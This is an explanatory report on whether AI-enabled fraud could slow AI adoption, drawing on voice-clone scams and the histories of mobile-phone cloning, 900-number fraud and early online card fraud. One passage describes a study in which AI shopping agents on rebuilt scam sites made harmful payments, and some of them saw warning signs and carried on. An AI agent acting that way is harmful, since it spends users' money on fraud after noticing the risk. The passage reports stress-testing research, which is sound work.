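# Could a Wave of AI-Enabled Fraud Slow the Deployment of AI?

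## How fraud could slow the spread of a technology

AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which AI generates the message, voice, image, identity or conversation, or runs part of the scheme. In a typical "distress" scam, a mother answers the phone and hears her son crying that he has hurt someone in a car crash. A "lawyer" then takes over the call and asks for bail money. Her son is actually at work, and the voice came from software that copied a recording of him. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such calls in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In total, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million.

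Skilled swindlers have always been able to manufacture trust. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on how such schemes work on their victims, argues that generative AI (software that produces text, sound and images) has "industrialized" the process. Work that once took months with one victim can now be done with thousands of people at once. The FBI describes investment swindlers who use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and who show their targets fake videos of celebrities and chief executives. Some definitions of fraud are wider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, groups fraud with cheating, blackmail and the manipulation of beliefs. The narrower sense, in which victims lose money, suits a question about adoption because whoever bears the loss may then use, sell, insure or fund less of the technology.

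The question is whether fraud of this kind could hold back the deployment of AI (the release of AI systems and their use by people and firms), the insurance that firms buy for it, or investment in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Mobile phones, web shopping and email all went through fraud epidemics, so their histories can serve as a comparison.

### What would count as a slowdown

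Fraud has slowed the spread of a technology if use, insurance cover or investment grew measurably less than it would have without the fraud. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fraud, so its effect is easy to overestimate or underestimate. If the share of adults using a service rises from 40% to 50% in a year but would otherwise have reached 55%, fraud slowed its spread even though the service gained users. Good evidence would be a break in a trend that nothing else explains, or a difference between two similar groups, only one of which faced the fraud. Polls showing that people trust a service less are weaker evidence, because many of those people keep using it.

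The amount stolen is an incomplete measure of how much fraud could slow a technology's spread. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) divides the costs of a crime to society into direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Direct losses fall on victims and include stolen money and time spent resetting passwords. Indirect losses fall on everyone because the crime exists, whether or not a given attempt succeeds. For example, people use electronic services less when they lose trust in online transactions. Defence costs include filters, fraud detection and policing, as well as the inconvenience of having a genuine message filtered out.

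A slowdown is mostly an indirect loss, and indirect losses can far exceed what the criminals earn. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on spam prevention. Large thefts can also occur while a technology is thriving. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a post on the researchers' security blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reported that when the group repeated its study seven years later, payment fraud had doubled but had fallen slightly as a share of payments, because people were paying for more things electronically.

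### Five routes

Fraud could reach the growth of a technology in five ways.

1. Users withdraw. People give the service up, use it for fewer things, or never start.
2. Sellers or carriers stop offering it. The firms that supply a service pay for refunds, disputes and investigations, and some drop the service or close it to the riskiest customers.
3. Insurers exclude or reprice. A firm that cannot insure against a kind of loss, or can do so only at a painful price, may put off the project that would expose it.
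4. Investors hold back. They expect fewer customers or more lawsuits, and so pay less for a share of the future revenue.
5. Governments or laboratories restrict releases. A government bans, licenses or delays a product, or the developer itself withholds a model or a feature such as voice cloning.

Some of these routes work faster than others. Users usually withdraw from a technology slowly, through millions of small decisions, whereas a few underwriters or officials can act before most of the public has noticed a problem. The routes also reinforce one another, since an insurer's decision to exclude a risk from coverage gives investors a reason to worry.

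A company that voices concern about AI-enabled fraud does not necessarily withhold money from AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the National Bank of Canada's 2025 annual report, in which the bank warns of synthetic identities, deepfake impersonation and automated phishing. The bank was writing as a likely target of such fraud. Its warning might make shareholders nervous about banks or lead the bank to buy more AI to catch fraudsters, but neither reaction takes money away from AI developers.

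### When a person stops using a service

A simple rule describes the choice of a user who weighs only money. A person keeps using a service while

B > p × L × (1 − r) + c

Here B is the yearly benefit of the service, p is the person's perceived chance of being defrauded in a year, L is the loss if that happens, r is the refunded share of the loss, and c is the yearly cost of precautions.

Suppose a service is worth $300 a year to a user who takes no precautions and could lose $2,000 to fraud, with no refund. The expected loss equals the benefit when the yearly probability of fraud, p, is 15%, so the user stops once they perceive a higher risk than that. If a bank refunds 90% of the loss, even someone certain to be defrauded every year would lose only $200 and come out $100 ahead, so no probability of fraud would make them quit. The refund shifts the other $1,800 to a bank, a seller or a platform,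 and the main question becomes whether that firm keeps offering the service. Liability rules, the laws and contracts that set who bears a fraud loss, therefore determine which of the five routes is affected, and they differ considerably between countries.

Reported losses from phone fraud are well below the threshold. Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread* reports a survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries, conducted by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls. One in 12 Americans surveyed said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, and the average loss was $682. The expected loss is therefore about $57 per person a year, and few people value their phone at less than that.

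The AI complaints to the FBI look different, with few victims and very large losses. The average loss is roughly $40,000, and at that L a $300 service stops being worthwhile once p passes 0.75%, or 1 in 133. The reported risk is far lower, since 22,364 complaints is about one for every 15,000 US residents. Even if fifty victims stayed silent for each one who complained, the chance would be around 1 in 300. But p is the *perceived* chance, and a week of news about cloned voices can raise it a lot even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

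Precautions may matter more than losses. If the expected loss (p × L) is $57, a user with a $300 benefit would give up the technology only if checking, calling back and missed appointments cost another $243. That is plausible for someone who runs a business by phone.

People can also apply the rule call by call. Calls from unknown numbers are worth little on average and carry most of the risk, so people stop answering those first. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* reports that only 14% of those surveyed answer such calls immediately, while 28% reject them at once and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a voicemail. In official UK research, *Experiences of suspicious calls texts and app messages* (2024), most people said they were unlikely to answer a call from an unfamiliar number, but over half of the mobile users who check the number said they at least sometimes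 do.

The rule leaves out several factors. Fear is not proportional to expected loss, and a person with $500 in the bank cannot treat a 5% chance of losing $2,000 as a certain loss of $100. Shame drives some victims off a service permanently and keeps them quiet about the fraud, so other people underestimate p. Most people never do the calculation and keep using a service out of habit. Someone whose doctor, employer and bank all insist on the phone will tolerate a lot of fraud before giving it up. B also changes, since a phone is worth less to each owner as other people stop answering.

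### Why honest sellers leave

The classic account of how dishonesty shrinks a market is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). It uses the example of second-hand cars, where owners know whether their car is bad (a "lemon") and buyers do not. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, all cars sell at one price, which reflects average quality, and owners of good cars won't sell at it. Their exit lowers the average, so buyers offer less and more owners drop out. In Akerlof's worked example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only cars of quality 0 to 1 come to market. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than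 to its owner. The cost of dishonesty therefore includes both what victims lose and "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence".

A bank that calls customers about a suspicious payment is in the same position as the owner of a good car. Its calls sound just like a fraudster's, so customers hang up on both, and at some point the bank stops calling. But a market collapses completely only when buyers have no way to tell sellers apart, and markets tend to develop ways to do this. Akerlof lists guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, brand names, which give cheated customers a way to punish the seller, and licensing. A refund promise is a guarantee of this kind, and it raises r in the decision rule. How much damage a wave of fraud does probably depends on whether these remedies arrive before the honest sellers have left.

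### The insurer's vocabulary

Akerlof thought that insurance could fail in the same way. As the premium rises, the customers who stay are increasingly those who expect to claim, and in the extreme case no premium covers the insurer's claims. Before that point, insurers can pull back in several ways.

The loss ratio is claims incurred as a share of premiums earned, so an insurer that earns $100 million in premiums and incurs $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70%. When loss ratios climb, insurers raise prices and turn customers away. Insurers call a period when insurance is expensive and scarce a hard market, and one when it is cheap and plentiful a soft market. An exclusion is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from coverage, and affirmative cover is wording that expressly includes one, in this report losses involving AI. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within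 a policy. For example, a firm with $5 million of cover might collect at most $250,000 if an employee wires money after a call from a fake chief executive.

Higher premiums and tighter insurance terms do not by themselves show that anyone slowed their use of a technology. In response to a run of cyberattacks, US insurers raised premiums, lowered limits for riskier industries, added exclusions and moved cyber cover out of general policies into separate ones, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* (2022). Meanwhile, the share of clients who took cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020.

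### The tool and the channel

AI-enabled fraud may damage trust in the channel it comes through, such as phone calls, email or web shops, more than trust in the AI tools used to make it. A mother who paid bail because a cloned voice convinced her that her son had been arrested will probably distrust the next call from an unknown number, but that experience gives her no reason to stop using a chatbot to draft letters.

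Surveys are consistent with this. Hiya's *Survey* reports that 34% of respondents said their trust in phone calls had fallen, while 16% said it had risen. MediaPost's *Spam, Scam Jitters* reports that 82% of respondents to a 2026 poll by Truecaller, a caller-identification company, had ignored important calls or texts for fear of fraud, up from 59% in 2024. Both companies profit from worry about calls, so the levels they report deserve some suspicion.

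*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) gives more neutral evidence from an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real or fake. Compared with players of a 2021 version, they caught fakes about as often (71.2%, from 72.9%) but recognised genuine recordings only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. The players were volunteers, and some of the real clips came from collections published after 2021, so part of the drop may be due to differences in the recordings. Still, a drop is what one would expect if fraud damages trust in the channel itself, in this case voice.

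If fraud victims blame the phone rather than AI, the main effect is that users are less likely to stop using AI. Insurers can still exclude AI losses, and governments can still restrict voice cloning.

Fraud can also reach people through the AI product itself, so that the tool and the channel are the same. The clearest case is the AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as buying goods, on a user's behalf. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents running on six AI models ordinary errands to do there. The agents took the harmful step, such as making a payment, on 11% of the sites with the most careful model (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% with the least careful (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). One agent sent a $150 rental deposit to a private owner although the site stated that the deposit would not count toward the rent. When asked directly whether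 a site was a scam, the models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams, but some agents noticed a warning sign mid-task and carried on, as if the user's request had authorised it. Adding a one-sentence warning made the agents harder to fool but also less likely to finish errands on honest sites, which is another form of c in the decision rule.

A shopper who loses money this way has good reason to blame the agent. How many would quit depends on how often agents land on scam sites, which the experiment did not measure because each test began with the agent already on one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 50 purchases a year and lands on a scam shop once in every 200 purchases. The yearly chance of a loss is then about 3% with the most careful model and 9% with the least careful. Both are below the 15% at which the $300 service stops being worth a $2,000 risk, but the least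 careful model could exceed 15% if the agent bought three times as much from the same mix of shops.

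## Telephone fraud, 1985 to 1999: cloned mobile phones and 900 numbers

Two frauds hit the American telephone industry in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Thieves copied the identities of mobile phones and charged their calls to the owners. Crooked operators rented 900 numbers, which charge callers by the minute through the phone bill, and used them to sell worthless job leads and credit cards. Mobile phone use kept growing through the worst years of cloning. But revenue from 900 lines fell by more than a third in one year, and the last big carrier had dropped them by 2013.

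### How cloning worked

A phone company can identify a landline by its wire, but it identified an early mobile phone only by two numbers: its telephone number and a serial number set in the factory. According to Ko's *Attacks on Cellular Systems*, an account from the laboratories of the carrier GTE, the phone sent both numbers over the air whenever it was on, even when no one was making a call. Most carriers used an unencrypted analogue system. O'Brien (1998), an FBI agent writing for police in *Telecommunications Fraud*, reports that people could often pick up the signal with a shop-bought scanner after removing a wire or two from it.

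A thief with a reader costing between $700 and $2,000 collected pairs of identifying numbers from phones in passing cars and programmed each pair into another handset. The network could not tell the two phones apart, so it connected the clone's calls and billed them to the original's account. In July 1996 police and Secret Service agents arrested two people in Brooklyn who had allegedly gathered the details of more than 80,000 phones in six months, using equipment on a 14th-floor windowsill near a busy parkway. RCR Wireless' *The Crime Defined* describes an older trick, tumbling, in which the altered phone changed its serial number with every call so that each call appeared to come from a new or visiting customer.

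The owner of the original phone got the bill but seldom had to pay it. When the customer complained, the carrier absorbed the charges and issued a new number, according to FindLaw's *Cellular Fraud*. The refunded share r in the decision rule was therefore close to 1, and the customer was left with the nuisance of telling everyone the new number.

A carrier's loss from a cloned phone depended on where the clone was used. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating "Clone 'n Roam" Fraud in Markets*, from early 1996, puts the loss in a typical case at $500 to $1,000. When the clone was used in the carrier's home market, much of that was airtime the carrier could not bill. But if thieves read a phone's numbers in Louisville and used the clone in Miami, the Louisville carrier had to reimburse the Miami carrier, and the charges could reach thousands of dollars before the customer saw a bill. By early 1996,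 most cloners had switched to using clones outside the home market.

### What it cost, and whether phones spread more slowly

The carriers' trade body, the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), put fraud losses at more than $800 million in 1996, about 4% of the industry's revenue. By 1998 its estimate had fallen to about $150 million, less than 0.5% of revenue (Gregson 1999, *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?*). AirTouch, a large Californian carrier, estimated a smaller decline. Its head of fraud prevention told a conference in November 1998 that the industry had lost $840 million in 1996 and would lose $450 million in 1998, or 1.5% of revenue (Gregson 1998, *Fraud Shows First Decline*).

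The two estimates agree for 1996 but differ by a factor of three for 1998, probably in part because of how carriers recorded subscription fraud. In this kind of fraud, a person signs up under a false name and never pays, which looks the same as ordinary bad debt in a carrier's accounts. A fraud manager at BellSouth told Gregson that, as a rule of thumb, a third of bad debt was subscription fraud.

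AirTouch's figure also fits better with other evidence. An analyst quoted by RCR Wireless in early 1996 attributed about half of all cellular fraud to cloning. If cloning had almost disappeared and other fraud had stayed the same, losses would have fallen from $840 million to about $420 million. For the CTIA's figure to be right, other fraud would also have had to shrink by about four-fifths, at a time when fraud managers were complaining that subscription fraud was growing. Losses probably fell by closer to half.

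Estimates for earlier years are just as rough. For 1995 they include at least $500 million (Ko), $650 million (O'Brien) and about $800 million. A speaker at the industry's 1997 fraud conference put US losses at $4 billion, which would have been between an eighth and a fifth of the industry's revenue and is hard to reconcile with the other estimates.

Fraud had no visible effect on the growth of mobile phones. Ko counted at least 38.2 million US subscribers in 1996, or 14.5% of the population. That was 112 times as many as ten years earlier, which implies about 340,000 in the mid-1980s. About 11 million new subscribers were joining each year. For the next two years, AirTouch's percentages imply that industry revenue rose from about $21 billion to $30 billion. Airtime prices were falling, so use must have grown faster than revenue.

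Mobile phones might have spread a little faster without the fraud. At its peak, fraud cost carriers about two weeks' revenue a year, or roughly $21 per subscriber, and the same analyst warned that clones overloaded the network and drove some customers away. The one clear retreat was in roaming, which carriers restricted within Latin America and between Latin America and the United States for fear of fraud. But nobody has pointed to a break in the growth trend, and a slowdown too small to notice when carriers were adding 11 million subscribers a year cannot have mattered much.

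### What stopped the cloners

Carriers first tried PINs. In New York, Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile made customers enter a secret code before each call, and reported fraud cases fell 80% between January and July 1995. Then thieves learned to intercept the PIN over the air along with the other numbers, and fraud rose again.

Profiling software compared each customer's calls with their usual pattern and raised an alarm when, for example, one account made two calls at once. It caught a clone only after the clone had made some calls. Radio fingerprinting worked sooner, because every transmitter has small quirks that equipment at the cell site could compare with a stored record for the account. RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight* describes one such product, which its maker said cut off a mismatched phone in under seven seconds. The method was weakest when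 the carrier first recorded the fingerprint.

Authentication removed the original flaw. Each phone held a secret key, programmed once, and the carrier kept a copy. When the phone tried to make a call, the network sent it a challenge. The phone calculated an answer from the key, and the carrier checked it against its own calculation. The key was never transmitted, and each challenge needed a different answer, so a scanner could not pick up what was needed to clone the phone.

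Authentication spread slowly because carriers had to refit their networks and get new handsets to their customers. By 1997 AT&T Wireless had it in 105 markets, according to RCR Wireless' *With Help of Authentication, Wireless Fraud Is on the Decline* (1997). Small carriers held back, and the CTIA's head of fraud understood why, asking who would install $10,000 of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem. But as the big markets adopted authentication, thieves moved to the unprotected ones. A carrier in Georgia eventually installed it and made sure its roaming partners did too.

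The federal Wireless Telephone Protection Act, signed on 24 April 1998, made it a crime to possess or sell cloning equipment, and prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to defraud. The law must have helped, but it came late. The CTIA's president had already announced in 1997 that the industry had "turned the corner". Ordinary policing may have done more, at least in some cities. Los Angeles had about 1,800 arrests for cellular fraud in 1995, up from 500 the year before.

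Whether the thieves moved on to another fraud is disputed. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, concluded that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated cloning and tumbling by the end of the 1990s. They found that the measures had apparently been worth their cost, and saw little sign that thieves had switched to other kinds of cell phone fraud.

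Some cloners surely switched to subscription fraud, but total losses could hardly have halved if most of them had. People in the industry saw it differently. In *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game* (Gregson, 1997), a BellSouth fraud manager said "We've come full circle," meaning that subscription fraud had come first, given way to cloning and then returned. But subscription fraud was bound to become a larger share of the total once cloning collapsed, even if no cloners took it up. Any subscription fraud that carriers failed to recognise was left in bad debt and is missing from every count, so losses may have fallen by less than the counts show.

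### The 900-number boom

Several firms handled each 900 call and took a share of the charge. An "information provider" set the price and either recorded the message or hired people to talk to callers. A long-distance carrier such as AT&T carried the call, often for a service bureau that handled the technical side for many small providers. The caller's local phone company added the charge to the ordinary phone bill and collected the money. The caller needed no card or account, so anyone who could reach a phone could buy, including a child.

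The business grew very fast, from 233 providers in 1988 to about 14,000 in 1991, according to the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business. The FTC's *Comment of the Staff of the Bureaus of Economics and Consumer Protection* (1991) put spending on caller-paid lines of all kinds at about $1 billion in 1990, for about a billion calls. Much of this was harmless. Callers heard stock reports and legal advice. A toy appeal that Christmas raised almost $19 million from 4.7 million calls. A line on which fans could hear the rap duo DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince drew about 4.5 million calls in three years, according to Marketplace's *Why don't we use 900 numbers anymore?* (2021).

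The FTC sued operators whose job lines gave out old or useless listings, and others whose "gold" credit cards worked only for goods in the seller's own catalogue. Its staff sampled 126 of the numbers that consumers had complained about. Seventeen involved prizes, 11 credit and 10 jobs, and 16 involved calls that children had made without permission. The staff could not tell what another 48 had sold, because the bill showed only a phone number. Southwestern Bell reported that customers contested about 20% of 900 charges, compared with 1% of long-distance charges.

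Revenue from 900 numbers then fell from $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992, with no more than $580 million expected for 1993, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993). Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. Marketplace gives a peak of $3 billion in 1992, while an Associated Press story, *1-900 Numbers Going AT&T-away* (2002), describes $3 billion as a forecast for 1993 that the industry never met. Chief Marketer's *Pay-Per-Call to increase at Declining Rate, Survey Says* reports $1.6 billion for 1998, but that total includes local 976 numbers. The 1991 and 1992 figures are the best measure of the fall because they come from a single estimate.

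Fraud probably caused much of the decline, both by scaring callers away and by leading carriers to restrict the lines. Carriers began doing so before Congress acted in late 1992 and the FTC's rule took effect a year later. MCI required each call to begin with a message stating the price, and Sprint banned romance, job and credit-card lines and capped calls at $15, as BankersOnline noted at the time. Many crooked operators left before the federal rules took effect.

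Some of the $330 million drop was therefore money that swindlers had been taking. If the fraudulent charges were exactly the fifth that callers disputed, their removal would explain about $176 million of the drop, or roughly half. This estimate is crude because some callers disputed honest charges and many victims paid without protest. No one measured how much legitimate business disappeared along with the fraud.

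### The 1992 Act and the unpaid bills

The Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act of 1992 required the FTC to write rules for 900-number services. From November 1993, advertisements had to show the price, and any call that could cost more than $2 had to open with a free message naming the company and the charge, so that the caller could hang up without paying. Operators could not aim services at children under 12 unless the services were educational. Companion rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required phone companies to offer to block 900 calls from a customer's line and barred them from cutting off a customer's service over unpaid 900 charges.

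Complaints about 900 numbers fell sharply, and both industry and consumer groups praised the rule in the FTC's 1998 review, *Pay-per-Call Rule*. But in this case the swindlers did move, to supposedly toll-free 800 numbers and to international numbers, where a foreign phone company shared the price of the call with the operator and the caller had no right to dispute the charge. In 1996 the National Consumers League received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers.

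The ban on disconnection protected people who had been cheated, but it also let anyone refuse to pay a legitimate bill. One operator told the Associated Press that people often denied making calls when a husband or wife saw a charge from a psychic or sex line. *Bad Debt Rising in Personals Business*, published by AAN, a trade group of weekly newspapers that ran personal ads on 900 lines, estimated that providers and their clients were losing more than $200 million a year. Even on the $1.6 billion estimate of the market, that is more than an eighth of revenue. Bad debt was normally 2% to 4%, but it had reached 10% at a Miami paper.

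This problem began before the Act. AT&T's 1990 contract let it remove any charge a caller disputed, while the service bureau still owed AT&T for carrying the call, according to Sidley & Austin (1990), AT&T's lawyers. By 1991, Florida regulators had drafted wording for phone bills telling customers that they would not lose their phone service over such charges (Florida PSC, 1991).

Unpaid bills did the most damage to the cheapest lines, assuming providers owed AT&T's fees whether or not callers paid. In the Associated Press story, the basic fees were 35 cents a minute for carrying the call and 12% of the charge for billing, so the per-minute fee was a larger share of the charge on a cheaper line.

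| Price per minute | Provider keeps if all pay | Provider keeps if 20% refuse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 (psychic) | $4.05 | $3.05 | −25% |
| $0.75 (weather) | $0.31 | $0.16 | −48% |

The psychic line can survive that, but the weather line has lost half the money it had for forecasts, staff and advertising. This is a variant of Akerlof's problem, in which the honest seller leaves because it cannot afford the losses that dishonest sellers and callers have made normal.

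The phone companies then began to withdraw from billing for 900 numbers. US West stopped billing for psychic lines, and two other local companies planned to stop billing for services once 15% of the charges proved uncollectable. AT&T stopped accepting new 900 billing customers in January 2002 and ended the service for existing ones that December. Its spokeswoman said the decision was mainly financial but conceded that the reputation of some lines had probably played a part. An operator who ran lines for the Weather Channel blamed AT&T for failing to screen its customers and letting refused charges get out of control.

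Legitimate users lost their service too. AT&T had kept a separate "business-only" 900 service, which banks used to check that funds were available and employers used to verify job histories. Many local phone companies had blocked ordinary 900 calls but let these through. The FCC's *AT&T Communications' Application to Discontinue Domestic Telecommunications Services* (2003) allowed AT&T to close the service from February 2004. Sprint left the 900 business in 2008, and Verizon, which had absorbed MCI, left in 2013.

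### Fraud or the web?

Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia Business School, gave Marketplace a rival explanation for the decline of 900 numbers, which was that people had no reason to pay for information they could get free online. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (2023) also notes that the use of 900 numbers fell steeply after October 1998 and that many of the services became available free on the internet.

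The web cannot explain what happened in 1992, because hardly anyone had access to it then. It could explain most of what happened after 1998, but complaints about bad debt were also loudest then, so the dates alone do not settle the cause.

By 1997 many sellers still offered recorded talk by phone but had moved it off 900 numbers. Some told the FTC that refused charges and the carriers' high fees had driven them out. Consumer groups replied that the sellers really wanted customers who could not dispute a bill. Under either explanation, these sellers left because of the 900 billing rules, and the web had little to do with it.

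The business-only service had respectable customers and still closed, which may be evidence that the web displaced 900 numbers. AT&T expected to earn at most $55,000 from it in December 2003, against monthly costs of $500,000. But AT&T made that estimate months after telling its customers to find another supplier, so it is a poor measure of demand. One of those customers, which verified employment records, did move to an 800 number and the internet.

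Some of the trade also moved to credit cards. In 1998 the FTC told Congress that card billing was safer because card numbers are not public in the way phone numbers are, and because card networks vetted sellers and could spot early those with too many reversed charges. The 900 rule did not cover calls charged to most cards. A seller could avoid the phone bill by taking a card number over an 800 line, although some business users objected that their callers would not have a card to hand.

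Without the fraud, 900 numbers would probably have done better in the 1990s but still faded after 2000. Fraud cost the industry a large part of its revenue in 1992, and the measures taken against it made the lines a worse business for honest firms. The web then removed most of the reason to rescue them. If fraud ended them sooner, it was probably by a few years.

### Why carriers saved one service and dropped the other

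Mobile carriers bore the losses from cloning and owned the networks that could stop it. With losses at 4% of a $20 billion business, even an expensive refit made sense. With 900 numbers, the information providers absorbed most of the unpaid charges, but they did not control the bill and could not prove who had made the call. The local phone companies controlled collection and had little at stake. AT&T lost money when providers went bankrupt or vanished, but an analyst doubted that leaving the 900-number business would cost it much revenue, so leaving was cheaper than cleaning it up.

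Cloning also had a technical fix, because the thief was forging a phone's identity and a cryptographic key could expose the forgery. Authentication could not stop fraud on 900 lines, where the phone number and the caller were genuine and the lie was in the advertisement or the recording. The FTC's staff had pointed out in 1991 that announcing the price would do nothing about false promises. Blocking 900 numbers worked, but it shut out the honest lines too.

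Mobile phone customers and 900-number callers also had different alternatives. Nothing else let a person make a call from a moving car, so B, the benefit in the decision rule, was large, and most people put up with having their number stolen now and then. A caller who gave up a horoscope or weather line lost very little, and could turn to a newspaper, the radio or, later, a website. The sellers could also switch to billing by card, though they then faced chargebacks, which reverse the payment for a disputed sale.

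## Card fraud in early web shopping, 1995 to 2010

The web shops that began to open around 1995 faced the same chargebacks as the sellers who had moved from 900 numbers to credit cards. By 2000 fraud was costing online sellers up to several per cent of their revenue, and it probably helped close a handful of payment companies. Online retail sales still grew fivefold between 2000 and 2008. Fear of typing in a card number kept some people away, but it probably delayed the growth of web shopping by months rather than years.

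### Why the seller bore the loss

In a card-not-present payment the seller never sees the card. The shopper types in a card number, an expiry date and a billing address. The shop passes these to its own bank, which asks the bank that issued the card, over the Visa or MasterCard network, whether to approve the sale. The issuing bank checks that the account is open, that nobody has reported the card stolen and that enough credit remains. It answers within seconds, and the shop ships the goods. None of this establishes who typed the number, so a thief with a stolen number gets the same approval as its owner. (The gap reopens when an AI agent places the order.)

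Weeks later the owner finds the purchase on a statement and disputes it, which starts a chargeback. The issuing bank refunds the owner, and the seller's bank takes the money back from the seller. A high-street shop could defend itself with a signed sales slip, which a web shop didn't have. The web shop lost the goods and the payment, and usually paid a penalty of $15 to $30, according to a 2004 article in American Banker. A seller with too many chargebacks could lose the right to take cards, which would have put most web shops out of business.

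Suppose a web shop buys a camera for $80 and sells it for $100. Card fees averaged about 2.5% on the web, compared with 1.5% in stores, according to InternetNews' *Fraud Continues to Haunt Online Retail* (2002), so the shop earns $17.50 on a legitimate sale. On a fraudulent sale it loses the $80 camera and pays, say, a $20 penalty, so it needs almost six legitimate sales to recover the loss. If 3.6% of its orders are fraudulent, its fraud losses equal about a fifth of what it earns on the rest.

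Cardholders were in a much better position. US law capped a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and from about 2000, under Visa and MasterCard's "zero-liability" policies, the cardholder normally paid nothing. In a January 2002 survey by Gartner, a research firm, reported by InternetNews, 5.2% of online adults said they had suffered card fraud the year before, online or offline. Even if every victim had paid the full $50, the expected loss would have been $2.60 a year. In the decision rule, the refunded share r was close to 1, and a rational shopper had little to fear beyond the trouble of getting a new card. Fraud could therefore damage web shopping only by driving sellers away or by making shoppers more afraid than the risk justified.

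### How much fraud cost online sellers

The longest record comes from CyberSource, a Californian company that processed online payments and sold fraud-screening tools. Each year from 2000, it asked online sellers in the United States and Canada what share of their revenue they lost to payment fraud. The table shows its results for selected years alongside sales figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*.

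| Year | Revenue lost to fraud (CyberSource) | US online retail sales (Census) | Sales growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.6% | $27.2 billion | n/a |
| 2002 | 2.9% | $43.5 billion | 30% |
| 2003 | 1.7% | $55.7 billion | 28% |
| 2006 | 1.4% | $109.8 billion | 24% |
| 2008 | 1.4% | $138.1 billion | 4% |
| 2009 | 1.2% | $142.0 billion | 3% |
| 2010 | 0.9% | $167.0 billion | 18% |

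CyberSource's estimate of dollar losses to fraud rose from about $1.5 billion in 2000 to $4.0 billion in 2008, because sales grew faster than the fraud rate fell. MarketingProfs reported that the estimate dropped to $3.3 billion in 2009, and it fell by about another $600 million in 2010.

CyberSource's dollar losses and loss rates imply more sales than the Census recorded. For 2008, a loss of $4.0 billion at a rate of 1.4% implies sales of about $286 billion, twice the Census total. Part of the gap exists because the Census series leaves out online travel and financial brokers, as InternetNews' *Gov's E-Commerce Stats Surging* notes, and because CyberSource also counted Canada. Dividing CyberSource's losses by the Census sales gives rates of 5.5% for 2000 and 2.9% for 2008. These are higher than the published rates, but the decline is much the same.

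CyberSource had a commercial reason to make fraud look serious, and its first samples were small. Even in 2003 it questioned only 333 sellers, 47% of whom were its clients, according to Digital Transactions' *Online Fraud's Hidden Impact*. Other estimates are lower. Gartner estimated 2001 losses at just over $700 million, or 1.14% of online sales, about a third of the rates CyberSource found in 2000 and 2002. A Visa executive told American Banker that chargebacks were 25 to 30 cents per $100 of online purchases, compared with 7 or 8 cents in face-to-face sales.

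Visa's figure understates fraud because sellers often refunded angry customers before their disputes became chargebacks. Such refunds made up 51% of sellers' fraud losses in 2009. But even doubling Visa's figure to account for these refunds gives at most 0.6%, about a third of CyberSource's 1.7% for 2003. Perhaps the sellers who bought fraud tools, and so appeared in CyberSource's sample, had the most fraud.

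Sources agree more that the problem shrank. A 2003 survey by the Merchant Risk Council, an association of online sellers, card companies and software vendors, found that half of large merchants had chargebacks below 0.35% of sales, up from 38% a year earlier. The council's co-chairman also worked for a vendor of fraud software, so the source is not neutral, but a vendor has no obvious reason to exaggerate how fast its customers' problem is shrinking.

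### PayPal's crisis

PayPal was the major company that fraud came closest to putting out of business. It launched in October 1999 and let anyone with an email address send money charged to a credit card. When a cardholder disputed the charge, the card network treated PayPal as the seller and took the full amount from it.

Thieves soon automated the theft. According to *PayPal*, a podcast by the company's early investor Sequoia Capital, they wrote scripts that opened thousands of accounts and attached a stolen card to each. They charged $200 or $300 to a card, passed the money through other accounts and withdrew it to a bank. Other scripts collected the bonuses that PayPal paid to new users. The losses showed up late, because the first chargebacks tended to arrive about six months after a company began taking cards. In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a recorded talk, co-founder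 Max Levchin recalled that he and Peter Thiel had never heard of chargebacks until someone warned them, and that after six months without any they decided people were fundamentally good.

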